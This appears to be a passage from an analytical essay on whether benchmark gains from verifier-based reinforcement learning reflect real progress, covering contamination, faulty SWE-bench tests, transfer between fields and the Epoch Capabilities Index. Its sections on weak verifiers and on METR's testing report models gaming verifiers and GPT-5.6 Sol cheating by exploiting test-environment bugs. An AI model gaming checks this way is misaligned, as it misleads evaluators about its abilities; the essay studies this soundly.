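Two of the seven gains vanish, four shrink and one grows slightly. The percentages are rough, because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and changing only the random seed or settings can move a score by 3 to 5 points. The developers also reported different kinds of averages, and their own scores for the starting models may have differed from those used here. Tu and colleagues treat the mismatches as evidence that scores are sensitive to the test's set-up, but they still regard RLVR as effective on verifiable tasks, and the table supports both views.

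Scores can also rise because a model writes longer answers. Qwen3-8B, a model with an optional "thinking" mode, scored 25.4% on AIME 2024 with the mode off and 77.3% with it on. Its median answer grew from about 8,400 tokens (short pieces of text) to about 14,800. The improvement in mathematics is real for anyone able to use the longer answers, so the gain is misleading only if a developer credits it to something else, such as a new training method.

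### Guessing where a model used to abstain

Suppose a model attempts 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and gets 150 right. Its successor gets the same 150 right, but also attempts the other 400 and gets 40 of those right. The score rises from 15% to 19%, although the second model is no better at the questions the first one attempted.

Tu and colleagues found this pattern on factual questions. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave no usable answer to 1,136 questions, while a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason left 103 unanswered. On the questions that all the compared models attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. At 32 billion parameters, unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 63, but accuracy on the shared questions barely changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%. By contrast, between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, unanswered questions fell from 480 to 81 and accuracy on the shared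 questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

Qwen models that learned by imitating R1's written answers also stopped abstaining to about the same degree, so RLVR is not the only cause. The extra correct answers can still be useful, since the older model may have abstained on some questions it could answer. Their value depends on whether a user can tell them from the extra wrong ones. After reasoning training, the 14-billion-parameter model's confidence matched its accuracy less well, while R1's confidence matched its accuracy better than V3's did.

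### Memorised questions

Tu and colleagues looked for contamination by giving a model the first 80%, 60% or 40% of a problem's text and letting it continue with the most likely next word each time. They checked whether the continuation matched the missing text exactly and whether the final answer was right. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, and none in AIME 2025.

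Right answers alone are weak evidence of memorisation, because the AIME is harder than MATH-500 and a capable solver can often guess how a problem ends from its first four-fifths. Reproducing a problem's exact wording is much better evidence. Given 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-32B reproduced the remaining 60% word for word for a third of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. Both sets come from the same competition, but the 2025 exam took place after the model's release. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage over a Llama model at completing questions from SimpleQA, a test of general facts, so the AIME result does not simply reflect a general skill at completing text.

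This shows that some of the model's score on older problems may come from memory, but the starting model and the trained one share that memory, so it inflates the gain only if training makes the model recall answers more often. DAPO's model started from Qwen2.5-32B, which could not have seen the AIME 2025 questions. The trained model gained 35.9 points on AIME 2024 and 27.8 on AIME 2025, so most of the gain remained on unseen questions. Recall may explain some of the 8-point difference, but so may chance, since each exam has only 30 questions.

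### Training on the test set

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used deliberate contamination as a yardstick. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's official training questions and another copy, the "oracle", on the test questions themselves. Both copies then took the test. The Oracle Performance Gap, or OPG, is the oracle's lead as a share of the oracle's score:

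OPG = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) / oracle's score

On HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.2% before training. Reinforcement learning on the training questions raised its score to 75.2%, and the same training on the test questions raised it to 75.6%. The OPG is the difference between those two trained scores divided by the second, or about 0.5%. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the OPG ranged from −0.8% to 1.1%. It also stayed small with a different training algorithm, with a Llama model and on three other benchmarks.

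Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen questions is no longer a sufficient sign of generalisation. But successful learning would also produce a small gap between the model and the oracle when the training and test questions are of the same kind. A pupil who has properly learned long division from one set of exercises will do as well on a second set as a pupil who practised on that second set. If the model had only memorised its training questions, it would have fallen well behind the oracle. The small gap is therefore evidence against memorisation alone as the source of the gain, but it does not show whether the model improved at other kinds of questions.

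The oracle is also a poor proxy for memorisation. After reinforcement learning on the MATH test questions, Qwen2.5-7B still answered only 74.0% of them correctly, so it had evidently not memorised the answers. The training gave it feedback on whether its answers were correct but no worked solutions.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained models to imitate written answers and found gaps of up to 36%, which they treat as normal. These gaps are not a sound standard for healthy learning, because imitation mostly made the models worse. On MATH, the 7B model scored 68.8% before this training, 64.2% after imitating answers to the test questions and 42.0% after imitating worked answers to the training questions. In five of the eight cases, even imitating answers to the test questions left the model below its original score.

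Training on a tenth of the HeadQA questions raised the 7B model's score to 72.9%, achieving 90% of the gain from training on all of them. The model is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from so few right-or-wrong signals. It more probably learned to use knowledge it already had, or to give its answers in the expected form. Before this training, the 7B model had scored below the 3B model, which also suggests that something other than a lack of medical knowledge was lowering its score.

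Chen and colleagues then ran three stress tests. In the first, they trained separate models on each of MATH's five difficulty levels. The 7B models had similar average scores, between 78.6% and 80.1%, but their scores on the hardest level ranged from 52% to 64%. However, the 64% came from the model that had trained on those same problems. On a separate test, the same kind of model scored 52.5% on the hardest level, compared with 50% for the untrained model.

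For the second test, they trained a 7B and a 3B model on 2,000 closely related problems and tested each on five groups of 80 other problems, sorted by how much their wording and subject differed from the training problems. The 7B model's gain over its untrained version fell steadily from 7.25 points on the closest group to 1.25 on the fourth, and on the farthest group it scored 2.5 points below the untrained version. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.25 points on the closest group to a loss of 3.75 on the farthest. The decline appears at both sizes, so it is probably real. The evidence that training hurt performance on the farthest problems is weaker, since 2.5 points is two problems out of 80.

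The third test changed a familiar rule. One problem defined speed as time divided by distance and asked for the speed of a car that goes 120 km in 2 hours. The model used the usual definition and answered 60. The trained 7B model scored 41.2% on problems like this, compared with 74.8% on ordinary ones. This shows a weakness, but without results from an untrained model, the comparison cannot show whether reinforcement learning caused the weakness, reduced it or had no effect on it.

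### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks, which engineers selected from an older set in 2024 to exclude faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a later review of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not include, such as a particular name for a new function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. Another 5.1% had other problems.

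These faults lower scores because they make correct work fail. The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark if the other 362 are sound. A review of failed tasks will rarely find tests that are too lenient, since those turn up among the tasks that models pass. An audit by Rajan, cited in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), did look for lenient tests. It found that 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a similar collection accepted at least one wrong solution. These figures count tasks with flawed tests, and models may seldom submit the wrong solutions that those tests accept.

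Memorisation can produce false gains when a test is too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that was not clearly specified in the task, and the model's reasoning included the fact that this parameter had been added around a certain release of the software. A model that has memorised such details has a lower b in the formula than an equally skilled model that hasn't.

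OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Recall could in principle explain a rise of that size, since 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were memorised or how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had solved, so its audit proves that contamination exists but not how much of the gain it caused.

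OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Five months later it audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 for review. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement on each, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

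This audit found that some tests check too little, which raises scores because incomplete fixes can pass. This was the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Most of the other faults lower scores. The best result on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the newest model had passed all the lenient tasks with incorrect fixes and the oldest had passed none, the higher count would explain only 9.4 of those 57 points. Lenient tests that the filter missed would add to that. This estimate also doesn't cover whether a project's maintainers would accept the patches that pass.

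The best model's score of 80.3% is higher than either review would lead us to expect. By the agents' count, 72.6% of the tasks are sound and another 4.1% are too lenient, so a model that passed all of these and no others would score 76.7%. By the engineers' count, it would score 75.3%. The best model must therefore have passed dozens of tasks whose faults should have made an honest attempt certain or almost certain to fail. It may have guessed or memorized the unstated requirements, or the reviewers may have classed some sound tasks as broken.

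Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot easily identify the sound tasks and rescore models on them. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both still report their own SWE-bench results, with added footnotes about memorisation.

### Getting past a weak verifier

A weak verifier can distort training as well as testing, because a model rewarded for wrong work may learn to produce more of it. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles in which a model must find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The weak verifier checked only whether the output labelled each example correctly, so some outputs passed without containing a general rule. To catch these, the researchers renamed the objects in the puzzle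 and checked the same output again, since a general rule would still work with the new names.

Of the models tested, only those trained with RLVR, including the GPT-5 family, produced such outputs. Of the 498 cases, 458 came from the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The models trained with and without RLVR differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the verifier. Partway through training, the copy with the weak verifier began earning more reward than it would have under the stricter check, and the gap kept growing. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is the clearest case of *a* rising, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

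Zhang found no such growth with ordinary coding tests. He trained small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on simple Python problems. In one group the reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and in the other from a larger set of about a hundred. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points in the main experiment, but on new problems scored with the larger set, the two groups ended within 0.2 points of each other. Wrong programs that passed the original tests were about as common at the start of training as later, and the untrained models produced the same errors.

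The two results may differ because one shortcut works on many more problems than the other. In the rule-finding puzzles, the same shortcut passes on every problem, so a model that finds it is rewarded repeatedly, whereas a gap in the tests for one Python problem usually helps only with that problem. This explanation is a guess, and larger models or longer training might produce different results from Zhang's.

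Testers who catch a model exploiting its test still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It counts as cheating any behaviour in which a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

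| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the usual rule. Under the most generous rule, it is far ahead of both.

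Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task properly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It considers none of the three numbers a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

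## Whether training against automatic checkers improves other kinds of work

According to premise 3, gains from training on verifiable tasks transfer only partly to other kinds of task. One direct way to test this is to train one model in a single field and compare its scores before and after, both in that field and in others. In published experiments on reinforcement learning alone, transfer ratios (the average gain in other fields divided by the average gain in the trained field) range from about −0.6 to above 4. A reader of only one experiment could therefore conclude that training hardly transfers, or that it transfers extremely well.

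### Transfer between subjects that have answer keys

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, used RLVR to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems, and the third on 40,000 questions from other subjects that require more than recalling a fact. They then tested all three on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming, and five "knowledge" benchmarks that cover medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

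The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 on the other benchmarks, a transfer ratio of about −0.6. It improved in programming but declined markedly on knowledge questions. The programming copy also got worse on knowledge questions. The copy that practised on knowledge questions got worse on them, improved in mathematics, and stayed about level in programming. Its transfer ratio is meaningless because there was no gain in the trained field to divide by.

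Two further runs on mathematics show how much the ratio depends on the set-up. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, a ratio of 0.2. The original model, trained with a different algorithm, gained 4.0 points in mathematics but lost 1.3 elsewhere, a ratio of −0.3.

Hu and colleagues think that gains transfer between fields that require similar reasoning. To measure similarity, they had one model solve 1,470 tasks and another label each step of its reasoning by type, such as planning, execution or checking. They then calculated how much the mix of steps differed between fields, with 0 meaning that the mixes were identical. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge questions. The first figure fits the good transfer from mathematics to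 programming. However, the measure is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why training on knowledge questions improved performance in mathematics while training on mathematics worsened performance on knowledge questions.

The same researchers also compared 18 released models with the models their developers had started from. Most had been trained on mathematics or code, and a few on finance, chat or following instructions. On average, the released models gained 2.9 points in the fields they had been trained in and lost 3.2 elsewhere. But eight of the 18 got worse even in their own fields, and three lost more than 23 points elsewhere, enough to account for the entire average loss. The medians, which extreme results affect less, are a gain of 1.7 and a loss of 2.5, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size.

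Some of the largest losses may have little to do with ability. Fino1-8B, a model trained on financial questions, fell from 3.3% before that training to 1.3% after it on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research. Guessing would score about 33%, so even the score before training probably reflected something other than ability, such as whether the model gave its answer in the expected form.

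The results differ by field. Released models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in programming, and those trained only on programming gained 9.5 in programming and 15.4 in mathematics. Both groups therefore gained more in the field they weren't trained on. But across all the models trained on mathematics, programming or both, scores on knowledge questions fell by an average of 0.3 points.

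A larger model did better outside mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model (one that has been pre-trained but not trained further to act as an assistant). They tested it on three groups of four benchmarks. Its average in mathematics rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its average on other reasoning tests, which cover science, programming, planning and medicine, rose from 30.2% to 51.0% (the paper prints 60.0%, but the four scores average 51.0%). On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, it rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. The transfer ratios are 0.8 for the other reasoning tests and 0.3 for those that need little reasoning.

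Much of the 0.8 ratio comes from one benchmark, a planning test called ACPBench, on which the model went from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without ACPBench, the ratio falls to 0.36. Two copies of the model that Huan and colleagues trained quite differently also ended at about 69% on the test, so the base model may have been failing for a reason that almost any further training would fix. Instruction following, which matters in nearly every practical use, went from 69.2% to 70.0%.

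A program can check the answers to all these tests, so they measure transfer from one checkable subject to another. That should be easier than transfer to work that nobody can check automatically. Where transfer between checkable subjects fails, the benchmark gain overstates progress even on checkable tasks. The formula for the overstatement did not account for this.

### Learning by trial and learning by imitation

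The two copies that matched the planning score had learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained to reproduce example answers. Huan and colleagues used a larger Qwen model's correct solutions to the same mathematics problems as examples. One copy learned to imitate long reasoning and the other shorter answers.

| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
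|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitating long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitating short answers | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |

Training a model to imitate long reasoning improved its mathematics scores nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but more than halved its average score on tests that need little reasoning, a transfer ratio of −1.1. In a survey of more than 20 released models, most that had become good at mathematics failed to improve elsewhere, and models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than models trained by imitation.

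The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* refines this explanation. Its experiments indicate that the effect on other kinds of work depends on whether the model learns from text it generated itself, not on whether the training uses reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that a model was already likely to produce the wording of its own answers, so learning from them changes little else, while another model's answers push it towards wording it would rarely have produced.

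Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved the model's internal activity, and found smaller shifts after reinforcement learning than after imitating long reasoning. But the size of the shift doesn't explain the losses in scores. On tests that need little reasoning, the average shifts were almost the same, 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation, while the scores were 53.2% and 21.1%.

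The distinction matters for interpreting other evidence of poor transfer. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven released models that their developers had trained to fix SWE-bench-style bugs. Nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the web framework Django, so the researchers made three other kinds of task from Django's code: writing a function from its description, finishing a half-written function, and repairing a broken one after seeing the error report. They also tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

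The bug-fixing training raised the seven models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points. On the four other tests, scores rose in 10 of the 28 comparisons and fell in 18. In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 51.0% to 2.2% at completing half-written functions, partly because it stopped following instructions about the form of its answer. This is very poor transfer between closely related tasks, but most of the models had learned by imitating records of bug-fixing sessions rather than by training against automatic checkers.

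The exception is DeepSWE-Preview, whose developers used reinforcement learning. It gained 19.2 points on SWE-bench and changed by +0.3, +0.8, +4.5 and −0.9 on the other four tests, a transfer ratio of 0.06. It was the only one of the seven to improve on more tests than it declined on. So reinforcement learning avoided the damage here but brought almost no wider benefit. Each Django test has 359 tasks, so most of these small changes could be due to chance.

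The set-up may also have hidden some transfer. Shibaev and colleagues asked for each answer in a single step, without the software that lets a model search a project and run its tests, so they could not measure whether a model had become better at finding its way around a large project.

The researchers also trained their own models on each kind of Django task, again by imitation. Scores on the trained task rose by 5 to 23 points, but scores on other tasks improved in only five of 18 comparisons.

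### From checked answers to unchecked work

The argument about benchmarks depends most on whether training with an automatic checker improves work that has no answer key. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, using a program that checked the final answers. Their tests included two of open-ended conversation, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, another language model compares the trained model's replies with those of an early GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. AlpacaEval 2 is similar but corrects for reply length.

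| Test | Before | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 38.4 | 45.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.1 | 61.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 |

The average gain was 7.4 points in mathematics, 20.7 in programming and 31.7 in conversation. Dividing by the mathematics gain gives transfer ratios of 2.8 for programming and 4.3 for conversation. These results would refute the premise if it were that training with a verifier never helps with unverifiable work.

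But a ratio of 4.3 is hard to explain as mathematical skill spreading to conversation, since the model improved far more at conversation than at mathematics. For comparison, Yin and colleagues trained another copy directly on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model that scored the whole reply. That copy reached 79.4% on Arena-Hard and 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on mathematics produced 71% of that copy's gain on Arena-Hard and 45% of its gain on AlpacaEval 2.

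The early improvement in conversation was large but then stopped, and more verifiable training did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many questions drawn from many subjects, scored 65.0% and 30.3% on the two tests, about the same as the model trained only on mathematics. Yin and colleagues conclude that a verifier does not reward the qualities that make a good open-ended reply, however many questions it checks.

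Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics and programming, was almost complete. The copy trained on chat requests gained 7.6 points on MATH-500, compared with 8.2 for the copy trained on mathematics, and it gained almost as much in programming. Imitation again gave poor results. A copy that imitated 5,000 worked mathematics solutions dropped from 71.6% to 65.8% on MATH-500 and from 43.4% to 10.1% on GPQA.

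A verifier can also leave part of a single task unchecked. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two puzzles in which it had to find the best selection from a list and state its size. In one, it had to pick as many activities as possible that do not overlap in time. In the other, it had to pick the longest series of rising numbers, keeping them in their original order. For example, from 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the best selection is 335, 452, 606, and its size is 3. The reward depended only on the size, but the researchers also checked the selection.

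Training checked only the number of activities in the scheduling puzzle, but the model also got better at selecting them. Its most common answer over 256 attempts had the right number in 68% of cases, up from about 24%, and the right selection in 34%, up from 0.4%. The unchecked part gained about three-quarters as many percentage points as the checked part. On the rising-numbers puzzle, the model gave the right length more consistently but remained poor at finding the series itself. After a few rounds of training, it had stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a short final answer.

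Alam and Rastogi suspected that the model had learned to estimate the size from the look of the list. They found that simple features, such as the list's length and how often its numbers rise, explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none of the variation in the original model's. This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because these features also correlate with the correct size, so the answers of any model that became more accurate would also become easier to predict from them.

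Changing the reward changed what the model learned. When the researchers rewarded the full selection, the model's most common answer contained the right series in 42% of cases, up from about 8%. When they rewarded only the first step of the usual scheduling method, sorting the activities by finishing time, the model gave the sorted list as its answer and its accuracy fell to almost zero. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), which uses artificial tasks designed to make a model's strategy visible, likewise links how broadly RLVR's gains extend to the strategy the model learns, which a rising score for final answers doesn't reveal.

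### Practice at simulated jobs

Simulated workplaces are closer to office work than competition problems are. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop that sells computer parts, with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. The model works in customer support and has 23 software tools for looking things up and making changes. In one kind of task, it must find incompatible parts in an order, recommend replacements and calculate the new total.

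Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task. A language model judged the final response against the list, and the reward was the share of criteria met. This verifier is looser than an answer key, although each criterion is meant to check a concrete fact, such as whether the response points out that a power supply is too weak.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks, going through them once. On 150 tasks kept out of training, the share on which it met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. They also tested it on four outside benchmarks of tool use:

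| Outside benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single function calls (BFCL) | 91.5 | 93.5 | 2.0 |
| Several function calls at once (BFCL) | 91.0 | 95.5 | 4.5 |
| Retail customer service (τ²-Bench) | 68.7 | 76.1 | 7.4 |
| Long tasks with many tools (Toolathlon) | 18.8 | 25.6 | 6.8 |

A function call is a request that the model sends to a software tool. Toolathlon's 108 tasks range from managing servers to grading coursework. The average gain is 5.2 points on outside tasks and 11.4 points on the shop's own tasks, a transfer ratio of about 0.45.

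Toolathlon is the most informative of these tests because its tasks have little to do with customer support. The model also became more reliable on it, solving 17.6% of the tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3% before training.

Mehta and colleagues credit the realism, variety and quality of their environment, but they trained on no simpler environment for comparison, so practice with any set of software tools might have produced gains as large. The transfer ratio is also imprecise, since a score on 150 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. All six researchers work for Surge AI, which makes the environment and would benefit if developers believed that such environments teach general skills.

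### Why the results differ

The table gathers the ratios for reinforcement learning. A "tuned" model has had further training after pre-training.

| Experiment | Starting model | Trained on | Tested on | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Tuned, 1.5B | Mathematics | Programming and knowledge | −0.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Tuned, 3B | Mathematics | Programming and knowledge | 0.2 |
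| Shibaev and colleagues (DeepSWE) | Tuned, 32B | Bug fixing | Other programming | 0.06 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Tuned, 357B | Simulated support job | Other tool use | 0.45 |
| Huan and colleagues | Base, 14B | Mathematics | Other reasoning | 0.8 |
| Huan and colleagues | Base, 14B | Mathematics | Little reasoning | 0.3 |
| Yin and colleagues | Base, 4B | Mathematics | Programming | 2.8 |
| Yin and colleagues | Base, 4B | Mathematics | Conversation | 4.3 |

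The highest ratios come from base models. A base model has learned to continue text, so it may ramble or ignore part of a request even when it knows enough to answer well. Rewarding it for clear, correct answers can fix these habits, which then raises its scores on almost every test.

Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger model. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval, while the related 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5%. After training on mathematics, the larger model scored 87.2% and the smaller one 82.9%. The larger model could probably program before this training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) supports the same interpretation. Training on just one or two mathematics problems worked as well as training on thousands, and it also improved reasoning outside mathematics. The base model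 could almost solve the chosen problem before training, so it can't have learned much mathematics from that problem.

Yin and colleagues argue that their model learned more than how to format its answers. On MATH-500, formatting errors fell from 1.8% to 0.6% of answers, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. This is good evidence for mathematics, but they report no such breakdown for programming or conversation, where the gains were much larger. A model can also make fewer reasoning errors by using its existing ability better, for example by working through problems it used to rush.

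These gains are real for anyone who uses the model. But a base model needs to learn to behave like an assistant only once, and companies' successive releases have all been through that stage. Experiments that start from tuned models are therefore more relevant to whether gains from one release to the next are broad. The ratios in those experiments range from −0.6 to 0.45, which supports the claim that transfer is partial.

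The starting model also has to be good enough to learn from an automatic checker. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that reinforcement learning generalised better than imitation when the model could already solve some of the problems, especially on complex questions, but worked less well when the task was too hard for the model before training. This is because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

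Another part of the disagreement comes from how different the tested field is from the training field. Training on mathematics improves programming in nearly every experiment but helps much less with questions about law or medicine. Chen and colleagues found that the benefit shrank even within mathematics as the test problems became less similar to the training problems. Science questions fall in between, and the results for them conflict. Training on mathematics raised the GPQA score of Huan and colleagues' model from 42.6% to 57.7% but did not change the score of Yin and colleagues' model. The difference may partly be noise. GPQA's hardest set has only 198 questions, and the models that Yin and colleagues trained from the same base by reinforcement learning scored from 38.9% to 49.5% on it.

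For conversation, the size of the gain depends on the judge. Yin and colleagues mainly used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, from the same family as the model they trained. When they used Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, the score of the mathematics-trained model fell from 64.2% to 32.8% on Arena-Hard and from 29.9% to 8.9% on AlpacaEval 2. They did not have Gemini judge the original model, so the gain under that judge is unknown. The average gain could be at most 20.9 points, if the original model won no comparisons, instead of 31.7, and the transfer ratio at most 2.8 instead of 4.3. Under both judges, training on chat requests produced better conversation than training on mathematics.

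Direct comparisons give less support than the simulated shop result to the idea that broader training transfers better. Hu and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of mathematics, programming and knowledge questions. It gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 on knowledge questions. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, replacing mathematics with questions from many subjects added 5.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.7 on Arena-Hard when a verifier gave the reward. With a reward model, the same change added 13.5 and 7.9. Varied questions seem to help conversation mainly when the reward covers more than the final answer.

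### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained briefly in one field. Yin and colleagues' training run on mathematics took 2.6 hours on eight processors. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train much larger models for far longer and on many more kinds of task.

Gains might transfer better in larger models, which have more knowledge for training to bring out. Hu and colleagues argue that they do not, because when they compared smaller and larger models from the same families, the larger models' gains were higher by an average of 9.6 points in trained fields and 8.0 points elsewhere. But these averages depend heavily on one family, in which the 7-billion-parameter model lost 38.8 points outside its field and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 24.3. The paper's main comparison instead gives a loss of 23.3 points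 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Such erratic results are weak evidence about models many times larger. GLM 4.6 is much closer to frontier scale and its gains did transfer, but it is a single model trained once.

Longer training might make the gains narrower. Hu and colleagues tested their mathematics model at intervals during training, and the gap between its gains in mathematics and its gains elsewhere widened at first, then levelled off. They trained on a fixed set of problems, whereas a large developer can keep adding new ones.

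If developers widen the training set as Patel suggested, a model could also improve at most kinds of work despite a low transfer ratio, because practice in each field would only need to help with its close neighbours. But the gains from different fields might overlap or interfere, as they seem to have done in Hu and colleagues' mixture. Experiments on a single field cannot show which effect is larger, so their ratios cannot simply be used as τ when estimating how much a frontier model's benchmark gains overstate its progress.

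## Whether benchmark scores measure one general ability

The training experiments suggest that gains on checkable tasks transfer only partly to other work. Comparisons between released models seem to show the opposite, because models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on the others.

Epoch AI measured this pattern with rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Elsewhere, the same page counts 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, but its summary of the result fits the order given here. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as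 another coding test would be. If gains were purely narrow, a lead in one subject would be a poor guide to rank in the others.

Some of these correlations may be based on as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. But chance is unlikely to explain a median this high across so many pairs.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

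The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this agreement to give each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, such as an old model that would score zero on today's hard benchmarks and a new one that would score nearly 100% on yesterday's easy ones. Their equation places models and benchmarks on one scale:

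score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the predicted score rises as capability passes difficulty.

On this scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o's predicted score is σ(3 × (1.77 − 2)) = σ(−0.69), or 33%, and GPT-5's is σ(1.95), or 88%. If the difficulty is 3 instead, the predictions fall to 2% for GPT-4o and 26% for GPT-5.

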